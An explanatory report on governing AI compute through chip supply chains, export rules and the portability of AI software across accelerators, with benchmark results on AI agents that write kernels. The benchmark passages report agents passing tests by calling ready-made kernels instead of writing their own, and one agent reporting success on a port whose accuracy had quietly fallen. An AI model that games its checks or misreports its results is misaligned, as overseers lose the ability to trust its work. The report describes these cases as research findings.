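# Hardware Diversity, Portable Software and the Governance of AI Compute

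## AI compute as a point of control

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware on which it runs. "Compute" is short for computing power, and in practice it means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and several governments fund their own supercomputers. Researchers and legislators have also proposed tracking chips after sale, building controls into them, and making cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent chips.

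These measures took shape when one American company, Nvidia, supplied most AI chips and most AI software ran on its programming platform. Nvidia's dominance is weakening in both areas, as more firms, including Chinese ones, now design AI chips and developers can move software between chips more easily. Some controls depend on that dominance, while others depend on a different part of the supply chain. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how that chain works.

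### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small processing units can do many of them at once. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers first developed for video games. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs for AI. Other accelerators include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

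Nvidia sells more than hardware. In the *Business* section of its annual filing for fiscal 2026, the company dates its programming platform, CUDA, to 2006 and counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. A developer whose code calls CUDA's libraries has to rewrite or replace some of it before it will run on another company's accelerator. Engineers call this porting, and the amount of work it takes largely determines whether a rival accelerator is a real substitute. Nvidia warns investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms.

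A large model needs accelerators for pre-training, post-training and inference. In pre-training, the model learns from vast amounts of data on thousands of linked chips. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model for users. One copy may need only a few dozen chips for inference, so a rule aimed at very large clusters will catch pre-training more reliably than it catches a small group that has obtained a finished model and runs it privately. A popular service, however, runs many copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites Google's estimate that inference took 60 per cent of the energy used by the company's machine-learning work in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

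### From lithography machine to developer

Chipmakers produce advanced accelerators using lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines commercially. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, its NXE:3800E model processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, and makers of both logic chips (which calculate) and memory chips have adopted it. heise online's *Lithography systems*, an article on ASML's record orders, names TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix as examples of such manufacturers.

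The machine goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to TSMC, which builds up the circuits on a wafer layer by layer and then cuts the wafer into processors. A processor alone is not much use for AI because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. A memory maker such as SK Hynix therefore supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and a packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor in a single unit. Nvidia has announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on the next generation of memory.

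Nvidia designs and sells its chips, but they are made in factories owned by other companies, mostly in Asia. Nvidia does not always sell directly to the firm that will use the chips. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. A server maker assembles the accelerators into racks; one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell systems holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. A cloud company may then buy the racks, install them in a data centre and rent them out by the hour, so the AI developer using the chips often never owns them. Because chips can pass through several owners before reaching the user, their designer may not know where they end up, which is why there are proposals to track them.

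A chokepoint is a stage of this chain with so few suppliers that a rule imposed on them constrains nearly everyone downstream. The clearest case is EUV lithography, which has one supplier. Chip design was nearly a chokepoint in early 2024, when Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU market, though shares of that market change faster than the supply of lithography machines.

### The case for governing compute

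Sastry and colleagues gathered these facts into a general argument for using compute as an instrument of AI policy, and they explain at length why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. The idea is older than their paper. They name T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance, and they draw on proposals from 2023 for tracking chips and for customer checks at cloud companies. The American chip controls of October 2022 were also in force before their paper appeared.

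Their premise is that compute matters a great deal to what a model can do. The compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them once they are public. For example, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. They argue that hardware is different because it has four properties.

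Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it leaves physical traces, including heavy power use. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip system, the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. Buildings with that kind of power supply are hard to hide, although an underground site is conceivable. Satellite images of a data centre do not show whether its machines run AI or other software.

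AI compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by disconnecting it from the network or the power. Two parties also cannot use the same processing capacity at the same time, though they can both use the same published algorithm.

**Quantifiability.** Unlike the talent of a research team, computing power can be calculated from the number of chips and their speed, which makes it possible to estimate what a cluster could train. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a training run achieves 30 per cent of that, as Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, each chip delivers about 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At that rate, the same training would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for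 eleven weeks, and would cost roughly $100 million at $5.60 per chip-hour.

**Supply chain concentration.** A handful of firms dominate several stages, and newcomers need years and billions of dollars to enter.

Sastry and colleagues say that the concentration of supply enhances the other three properties, and they note that it could change. The properties depend on concentration to very different degrees. A cluster needs a great deal of electricity whoever designed its chips, and less efficient chips need more of it for the same work. Regulators can also still count compute if they have a measure that treats different designs alike. But with more suppliers, they can no longer get the information easily by asking one company for its sales records.

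Excludability covers two situations. The owner of a data centre can cut off a user regardless of how many chip companies exist. A government that wants to keep accelerators out of an entire country can do so only while nobody else will supply them. Export controls need this stronger kind of exclusion, which depends on there being few suppliers as directly as concentration does.

Sastry and colleagues derive three uses of compute in governing AI from these four properties. Visibility means knowing who develops and deploys advanced AI. Their examples include reports from cloud providers on large training runs and an international registry of chips. Allocation means steering compute towards some users and away from others, such as by subsidising university researchers or denying chips to a rival state. Enforcement means ensuring that people follow the rules. A cloud provider could withdraw service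 from a customer who breaks a safety rule, or a chip could be designed not to run without a valid digital licence. Sastry and colleagues call the enforcement ideas that depend on modified hardware highly speculative, and they did not all agree that the measures they listed were desirable.

Each of these uses relies on particular firms. The registry idea explicitly depends on the concentrated supply chain. Only a few factories can make the chips, so a regulator that knows their output has a nearly complete list of chips, and a smuggler would find it extremely hard to build a factory for unregistered ones. A digital licence needs the cooperation of every chip designer whose products matter. Withdrawing cloud service needs the cooperation of the cloud providers and involves chip designers very little.

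Another objection to using compute as a point of control does not depend on the number of suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread and partly because better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released competitive models at low cost despite the controls. Sastry and colleagues had already addressed the point about algorithms. They argue that efficiency lowers the compute needed for any fixed level of ability, but as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best models will still come from the few developers with the most compute. This supports controls aimed at the frontier, but it also implies that a capability that is dangerous however it compares with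 the best models will eventually require little compute. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, and two of the remedies it proposes, compute thresholds and checks on cloud access, are themselves forms of compute governance.

### Licences, foreign-made chips and rented chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for AI chips and grants or refuses licences. The present chip controls date from an interim rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later. An exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going,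 who will receive it and what they will do with it. Only some combinations of these factors require a licence, and some of those qualify for an exception.

Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can bring them under US export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the version of November 2024, a foreign-made item is covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a single "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rule for advanced computing also requires the item to be on a list that covers powerful AI chips and computers containing them. In addition, the parties must know that the item is going either to a listed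 country or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

#### Example – An accelerator with no American seller

Suppose a European firm designs a powerful accelerator. A foundry in Taiwan manufactures it, and one essential machine on the production line is the direct product of listed US technology. The buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing.

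An accelerator can be subject to US export rules even if no American company takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States, provided the seller knows who owns the buyer. The seller then has to work out whether it needs a licence.

The rule would not apply if neither the foundry's equipment nor the design depended on listed US technology or software.

The example shows why the rule depends less on who designs a chip than on the tools used and the chip's destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first aimed a version of the rule at one company, Huawei, and in 2022 extended the approach to other Chinese organisations in advanced computing, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts. In December 2024 BIS moved further up the supply chain, with new direct product rules meant to impair the production of advanced chips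 and new controls on high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table from the same month, sets out the rules by input technology, foreign output and destination or user. An item falls outside a rule if it fails any one of those tests. Even when a rule does apply, a factory may not comply, especially in a country whose government opposes the rule.

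Developers can also rent chips instead of buying them. No chip then crosses a border, because the accelerator stays in a data centre in, say, Virginia while a customer abroad sends it work over the internet. Researchers pointed to this early on as a possible loophole in the 2022 controls and proposed that cloud providers verify who is renting their compute. Renting does have one advantage for regulators, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller loses practical control of a chip on delivery unless the chip has a built-in control mechanism. But the provider also earns money from every customer it keeps, so Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators decide who gets access and providers carry out those decisions.

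US policy on chip sales has shifted back and forth. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule, which broadly restricted access to US chips, in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them. As of April 2026, Congress was instead considering tighter controls through the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

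### Three kinds of diversity

Discussions of a more diverse hardware market conflate three developments: more chip designers, more foundries and memory makers, and more cloud providers. Each could remove a chokepoint or only increase the number of firms that a rule has to bind.

A control holds if every supply route from the lithography machine to the developer passes through at least one firm that the control binds. If a new firm enters the market within the regulator's reach, the regulator can extend the control to it. This takes money and staff, and the control may be only as effective as the firm that complies least well, but it can still work. If the new firm instead completes a route on which no firm answers to the regulator, extending the control to more firms within the regulator's reach will not help.

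If five companies sold good accelerators instead of one, but all five used the same foundry and bought memory from the same few makers, the foundry and memory would remain chokepoints. The foreign direct product rule would also apply to all five products if the tools and destinations were the same. Controls that depend on the designer would be less effective. A tracking function in Nvidia's chips doesn't cover a competitor's chips, so regulators would need every designer to adopt one. Easier porting of software would weaken these controls further, because customers who dislike a control could move to an accelerator without it.

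More foundries and memory makers can open a new route to AI compute, but a new factory does not do so automatically. One that relies on ASML's machines and American equipment adds a supplier but leaves the chokepoint in lithography. A factory with wholly independent tools, in a country that rejects the controls, would remove it. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build such a supply chain, though they thought the task incredibly challenging. They also noted that Chinese industry had produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones in 2023. A phone chip shows that a factory can make an advanced processor, but not how many large accelerators it could make or where it would get the memory for them.

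Having more cloud providers makes compute harder to govern, but this has little to do with the variety of chips. Fifty small cloud companies may all own Nvidia hardware, while one large company may rent out accelerators of four different designs, and either kind of provider can check its customers. With more providers, regulators have more firms to supervise and a rejected customer has more places to try. That customer can complete its training run if just one provider with enough compute is outside the rules or careless about them.

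## What moving a model to another chip involves

How easily developers can switch away from an accelerator that carries a control depends on the software layers between the model and the chip. Some layers work on another accelerator almost unchanged, while others need new code from engineers who know that chip well.

### The software stack, layer by layer

A trained model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and code that combines those numbers with a user's input. Weights are only data, so a developer can copy them to any machine. But developers save memory by storing weights in formats that use fewer bits, such as FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits), and the software for a given accelerator may not support the chosen format. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide from the open-source project vLLM to running DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, directs users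 to a separately converted copy of the weights.

Most developers write model code in Python with PyTorch, a framework that supplies ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. The code usually names CUDA as the place to run them, but this is often only a small obstacle to moving the model to another chip. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model that its developers trained and served entirely on Ascend chips. One import line at the start of each program redirected every CUDA call to Huawei's software, so nobody had to edit those calls in the model files. The harder part was replacing a library of fast attention routines that does not exist for Ascend. The developers rebuilt the parts of the model that depended on it, using Huawei's own routines.

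PyTorch needs a backend for each type of accelerator, which translates PyTorch operations into instructions for the chip. The chip's maker usually writes it once for everyone. Google's TPUs have two backends. PyTorch/XLA records a whole training step and compiles it before running it, while its successor, TorchTPU, runs operations one at a time by default. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, warn of two problems in PyTorch/XLA that make a program much slower without producing an error message. An operation that the backend does not support may run on the CPU instead, and data that changes shape between steps can trigger repeated compilation.

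The compiler looks for operations it can merge, so that the chip does not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from a public contest in fast training on eight Nvidia H100s, then ported the program to eight of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Training on the H100s took 338 seconds without the compiler and 128 seconds with it. The first Ascend version took 563 seconds, or 4.4 times as long as the compiled Nvidia version, because Huawei's compiler could not produce a working program for the whole job.

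The 910C has about 76 per cent of the H100's peak throughput, but that alone would explain a ratio of only about 1.3. If compilation had sped up the Ascend program as much as it sped up the Nvidia one, the job would have taken roughly 213 seconds. On that rough assumption, the missing compiler accounts for more of the gap than the hardware does.

The layer beneath the compiler consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a particular accelerator. A kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and fetches the next tile while the chip works on the current one. The right tile size and timing depend on the chip, so less carries over to another chip at this layer than at any other. An Ascend chip has separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic, and Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANN Bench* that a programmer has to schedule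 both explicitly. Gao and colleagues work at Huawei, whose CANN platform is the counterpart of CUDA. They add that new model designs and number formats create a need for new kernels faster than people can write them by hand.

Hardware-neutral tools reduce this work. With the Triton language, for example, an engineer can write a kernel once and compile it for chips from several makers, but may still have to tune it for each chip to make it fast.

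A large model runs on many chips, which exchange partial results through a communication library. Huawei's is called HCCL. PyTorch hides most of the difference from the model's author, but whoever sets up the machines has to configure the library for the network that connects them. The vLLM guide, for example, includes setting several HCCL options before starting the model. Some of Huawei's kernels also combine communication and arithmetic in a single program, so engineers cannot always port the two separately.

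The top layer is the serving engine, which receives users' requests, groups them into batches and manages the memory that holds each conversation. vLLM and SGLang are the main open-source engines. The person running the service sees little change at this layer. V4 Pro starts on Ascend with the usual vLLM command, plus extra options for Huawei's compiler and number formats.

### Why inference usually moves first

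Inference needs kernels only for the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training also needs separate kernels for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and for the optimiser, which makes the changes.

A large pre-training run also needs many more chips working together than inference does. According to vLLM, one copy of V4 Pro fits on two of Huawei's servers, each with eight 128-gigabyte accelerators. The chips in a large pre-training run have to exchange results at every step, so one slow connection can hold up thousands of chips. A company can also move inference gradually, by sending a fraction of users' requests to the new chips and switching back to the old ones if something breaks. It can't easily do that in the middle of a training run.

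Errors in training are also harder to notice. An engineer can check an inference port by giving both systems the same prompts and comparing the answers, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. A faulty training port may run to completion but produce a slightly worse model. Sun and colleagues saw this happen when an AI agent moved a small fine-tuning project to a four-chip TPU. The program finished without an error and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent. The project's training library limited the size of each chip's updates before averaging them across the chips. It should have averaged them first, although the order would have made no difference on one chip.

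Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that small training runs can be moved to another chip. The experiments used at most eight accelerators, so they provide little evidence about whether training would run reliably on a cluster of ten thousand.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X

The best-documented port of a large model is the port of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in late April 2026, to the MI355X, an AMD accelerator. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source project that measures how fast different accelerators serve the same model, and the firm's staff tested V4 Pro from the day of release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report the results in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*.

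They measured both the number of tokens (pieces of words) that each user receives per second and the hardware's total throughput. An operator can trade one for the other, since serving more users at once raises the total but slows each user's output.

On Nvidia's chips, the open-source engines mostly worked right away. On the MI355X, the only working recipe Shan and colleagues could find was an unfinished version of SGLang from AMD's engineers. It delivered 1 to 2 tokens per second to each user, which is slower than most people read. It also could not load the original weights, which mix FP4 and FP8, and needed a copy entirely in FP8. AMD's own engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster for each user but could serve only one request at a time.

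The MI355X was slow because many operations had no proper kernel. When a kernel is missing or broken, engineers can fall back on PyTorch's general-purpose operations, which are correct but slow. AMD's team replaced these fallbacks over the following weeks, finishing on 19 May. The first update after release brought the largest percentage gain. A few days later the team got the FP4 weights working, which reduced the data the chip had to fetch from memory. New kernels for a part of the model that runs in every layer then helped the MI355X outperform Nvidia's H200, but only at settings where each user received tokens relatively slowly. The H200 is older than the B200 and GB300, which were in the same tests.

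Shan and colleagues report that throughput rose more than 100-fold by day 26, although the two builds in their chart are dated 25 April and 27 May, which is a slightly longer period. The hardware did not change, so this is strong evidence that a chip can lose nearly all of its usefulness when software is missing, and that a capable team can supply much of that software within weeks.

The figure is a much weaker measure of how good the port became, because it is large in large part due to the unusable starting point. If AMD had begun with software ten times faster and finished in the same place, the gain would have been tenfold, and its customers would have been better off during those weeks. The comparison also includes the change from FP8 to FP4, which is a real improvement for users but comes partly from doing less work per token. Nvidia's software also improved over the same period. The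 B200's output per megawatt rose by about 1.7 times between release and 5 June, a smaller gain because it had started from a working system.

In June, multi-machine serving was still missing for V4 Pro on AMD's chips. Such serving lets operators process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of machines and spread the model over many chips. A basic version for Nvidia's GB200 appeared almost immediately and gave up to five times the B200's performance at some settings. When Shan and colleagues published, vLLM supported it on AMD's chips for other models, but neither vLLM nor SGLang supported it for V4 Pro. A large provider using AMD's chips would therefore have given up one of the biggest available savings.

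Nvidia's own software also failed to run V4 Pro correctly at first. One kernel in TensorRT-LLM, the company's in-house serving engine, was written for models in which a certain dimension is always 4,096, but in V4 Pro it is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error without changing the kernel, so for more than a week the engine ran on default settings and produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis staff wrote the fix. Some of the work that seems to come from leaving Nvidia is therefore needed to support a new model design on any chip. Huawei had working software for V4 Pro on the day of release.

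### AI systems that write kernels

Since writing kernels takes so much expert labour, researchers have tried using AI agents to do it. An agent writes a kernel, compiles it, tests it against a reference, measures its speed and tries again. *AIPC* (2026) reports that the chipmakers AMD and Huawei publish instructions and tools for agents that adapt software to their chips.

In at least one test on Nvidia hardware, the best AI agent now writes faster kernels than experts. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 kernel-writing tasks for the B200, drawn from widely used AI software. Scores measure speed relative to a first correct attempt by the model Fable 5. Existing expert kernels scored 2.33. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2.68 and the other four models scored between 1.16 and 1.38. When the agents received a written explanation of the experts' design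 but none of their code, Astra scored 3.33 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.31.

The models succeed most easily on Nvidia's chips because they have learned from a lot of public GPU code. *AscendCraft* (2026) points out that far fewer Ascend kernels are public and that the chip's strict rules on memory and synchronisation leave less room for mistakes. Results on other hardware therefore matter more for a port.

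In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 110 common PyTorch operations in Triton for six platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed companies. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test case, and further checks caught agents that called an existing kernel instead of writing one. The coding agent Claude Code, using the Opus 4.6 model, got between 83 and 96 per cent of the operations right on every platform. Its correct kernels ran at 0.80 to 0.89 times the speed of the platform's own versions on five platforms, but at only 0.18 times that speed on one of the unnamed platforms, although the language was the same. Outside Nvidia, it used up to twice as many tokens and took up to twice as long as it did on Nvidia. An agent built specially for kernel work did worse at moving between chips, falling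 from 87 per cent correct on Nvidia to 25 per cent on Iluvatar.

Translation into AMD's own programming language seems to have been harder, at least for older models. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), 75.5 per cent of GPT-5's translations from PyTorch compiled but only 24 per cent gave correct results. A much smaller model reached 34 per cent after training on AMD kernels, which suggests that a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

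Common operations are also not the ones that matter most to a company serving a model. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 30 operations from Alibaba's live services and weighted each by its share of computing time. The top five made up about 64 per cent of the total. The team tested six models, mainly on an unnamed non-Nvidia accelerator. Opus 4.7's kernels were correct in 92 per cent of cases and, on the median operation, almost as fast as those in service. But the models did worst on the heavy matrix operations that take up most of the time. The best weighted score, from GPT-5.5, was 10.7 per cent of the hardware's theoretical limit. Several models also passed many tests by calling PyTorch or the vendor's ready-made kernels, which does not help when a port lacks those kernels.

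Yang and colleagues deliberately chose a kernel language the models had hardly seen, which made the test hard. When they gave an agent a library of reference kernels and optimisation notes, its kernels outperformed the hand-tuned production versions of both attention operations they tried. Gao and colleagues cite a similar result on Ascend, where a method that lets agents accumulate experience raised correctness from 11 to 83 per cent.

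Two groups have tested agents on whole programs. Chen and colleagues had an agent compare the compiled and uncompiled versions of each program on Nvidia hardware, work out what the compiler had improved, and make equivalent changes for the Ascend chip. Across 27 training programs, with up to 18 hours of work on each, this cut training time from an average of 4.0 times the Nvidia version's to 2.0 times. The method needs a working Nvidia version, so it helps developers who are leaving Nvidia more than those who never had access to its chips.

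Sun and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 5.5 to move ten small research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs. Eight still achieved what the original project had set out to show. The agents' tokens cost between $2 and $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. A completed TPU run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as the GPU run. All ten projects fitted on a single small accelerator, and the sample left out projects that looked hardest to move.

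Agents probably do shorten ports already, mostly in the early and middle stages. Within hours, they can get a program running, replace slow fallbacks and find the obvious inefficiencies, the kind of work that occupied AMD's engineers for most of May. There is less evidence that they can get a port to competitive speed on a chip with little public code, or make thousands of chips work together. None of these groups timed the port of a frontier model with and without AI help. The tests by Zang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so agents may now do better on unfamiliar chips than those results suggest. As writing the code becomes less work, checking that the ported model still behaves as it should will take a larger share of the effort.

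### Reading an announcement

Companies often announce that a model "supports" a new accelerator. This can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- "Runs" means that the chip produces correct output at some speed. The MI355X met this standard on release day at 1 to 2 tokens per second per user. Day-0 support, meaning working software on the day a model comes out, may amount to no more than this.

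- "Runs at competitive cost" needs a price per million tokens at a stated speed per user and a stated length of prompt. Shan and colleagues calculated $0.156 per million output tokens for V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300, at 50 tokens per second per user, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A rival's figure is comparable only if the conditions are the same.

- "Post-trained on" should mean that the backward pass works and that the chips updated the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, also requires the model to generate large numbers of sample answers. A developer could do that part on the new chip and update the weights on Nvidia hardware, so it is worth asking which part moved.

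- "Pre-trained on" is the hardest claim to meet. A reader should look for the number of new chips and the share of the run that they carried out.

An announcement that gives none of these details supports only the claim that the model runs. The difference matters for policy because if a rival's chip can serve finished models cheaply, a government has less control over who deploys them but may still be able to limit who trains new ones.

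## How many firms a rule must reach as suppliers multiply

Porting software quickly helps a developer avoid a control only if another company can supply enough accelerators. Outside China, four companies now ship them in large volumes: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia is still the largest by far, though the size of its lead depends on whether one counts computing power, revenue or chips.

### Shares of current supply

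*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, measures supply in "H100 equivalents". Each chip is weighted by its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The measure doesn't account for memory or software, so AMD's MI355X counted in full in late April 2026, even though it could barely serve DeepSeek's newest model at the time.

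Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* reports estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 per cent of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped from April to June 2026, Google for 25.4 per cent, Amazon for 4.6, AMD for 4.1 and the Chinese company Huawei for 3.2. Nvidia's share has been at least 58 per cent in every quarter since the beginning of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart in the same unit, puts it at about 65.5 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. The three-point difference means little, because most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The estimates for Amazon are the least certain. The figures also exclude the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which Epoch considers far less numerous than Google's or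 Amazon's.

Nvidia looks more dominant by revenue. It took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to July, while Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter to August. AMD's whole data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the quarter to September. Revenue understates Google's position because Google keeps most of its TPUs. The only sale of those chips is from Broadcom to Google, at a price that includes no markup for Google as the designer, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit.

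Counting chips has the opposite effect. The Taiwanese journalist 莊 reports in *輝達AI霸權鬆動* that JPMorgan expects custom chips such as TPUs and Trainiums to make up 42 per cent of AI chip shipments in 2026 and 53 per cent in 2027, overtaking GPUs. But on paper, a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system equals about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 about 0.66, so a buyer needs nearly four Trainium2s to match one of those GPUs. Computing power is the better guide for governance because it is the closest measure of what a developer could train or run.

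### Which developers use which chips

The industry-wide shares hide large differences between developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer had at the end of 2025, including what it rented.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Predominantly Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Mainly Google's TPUs |
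| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About half Trainium2 by power; the rest TPUs and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Nvidia and AMD |

The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.6 million), and the split of Anthropic's chips is based partly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Even so, a control built only into Nvidia's chips would have reached nearly all of OpenAI's computing, probably less than half of Anthropic's, and little of DeepMind's.

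Anthropic has since added AMD as a fourth supplier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, the company told investors before its stock-market listing that it manages its chips as "one fungible pool of compute". It also said its Claude Mythos Preview model had done the software work for AMD's MI355X in about three days, which used to take dozens of engineers six to twelve months.

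This is a company's claim to prospective shareholders. The three days cover only prompt processing for one model, and the comparison is with Anthropic's earlier ports to other chips, not with a team of engineers doing the same job. If the claim is roughly right, though, software no longer limits how quickly a leading developer can change suppliers. The chips themselves will still take most of a year to arrive. Anthropic's agreement with AMD, announced in July 2026, covers up to 2 gigawatts of chips, and the first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027.

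### Concentration and coverage

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Squaring the shares makes the index depend mostly on the largest firms, so it hardly changes when a firm with 2 per cent of the market enters or leaves.

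A regulator also needs to know how many firms a rule must bind to cover most of the supply. It can find out by ranking the firms by size and adding up their shares, starting with the largest, until the total reaches a chosen level, such as 90 per cent.

#### Example – Two markets and one foundry (illustrative figures)

Suppose three companies design all accelerators, with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Later there are four, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The same foundry makes every chip in both cases.

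| Stage | Calculation | Index | Firms needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three designers | 6,400 + 100 + 100 | 6,600 | 2 |
| Four designers | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 | 3 |
| The foundry | 100² | 10,000 | 1 |

Although the designers' index falls by more than half, a rule aimed at designers has to bind only one more firm. A rule aimed at the foundry covers the whole supply both before and after the change.

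The real market lies between the two sets of designers. Epoch's shares for April to June 2026 give an index of about 4,600. To cover 90 per cent of the computing power shipped, a rule would have to bind Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia and Google alone supplied 91 per cent of the computing power that did not come from Huawei. Given the errors in the estimates, a rule would have to bind two or three designers outside China. TSMC, the foundry that makes most of Nvidia's processors, also supplies Nvidia's rivals.

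Part of the apparent change since 2024 comes from what people count. Nvidia's figure of over 90 per cent in early 2024 was its share of data-centre GPUs, a category that excludes TPUs. Google was already making TPUs for its own use, so a rule that bound only Nvidia would have missed some of the supply even then.

Covering 90 per cent of supply is enough for a government that wants to know roughly where the world's AI compute is, but not for one that wants to deny compute to a particular group. Voronoi's figures imply that chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so a tenth of that quarter's supply is about 450,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for GPT-4, 10,000 H100s could repeat that model's training in eleven weeks. A rule meant to deny compute can therefore fail if any uncovered supplier has enough to sell, even if its market share is tiny.

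### Deals for future chips

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had fallen to 39 per cent, from over 80 per cent in 2023–2025. The figure comes from *The Icarus Files*, a report by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge From The Very Companies Driving The AI*). He has since lowered it to 28 per cent in a revised version (Exame, *Chips de IA*, 2026).

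Cembalest added up the power capacity of agreements that the large AI developers had announced for 2026 or later. Nvidia accounts for 12.11 gigawatts, custom chips developed with Broadcom for 10, AMD for 8, Amazon's Trainium for 7, Google's TPUs for 6 and the start-up Cerebras for 0.75.

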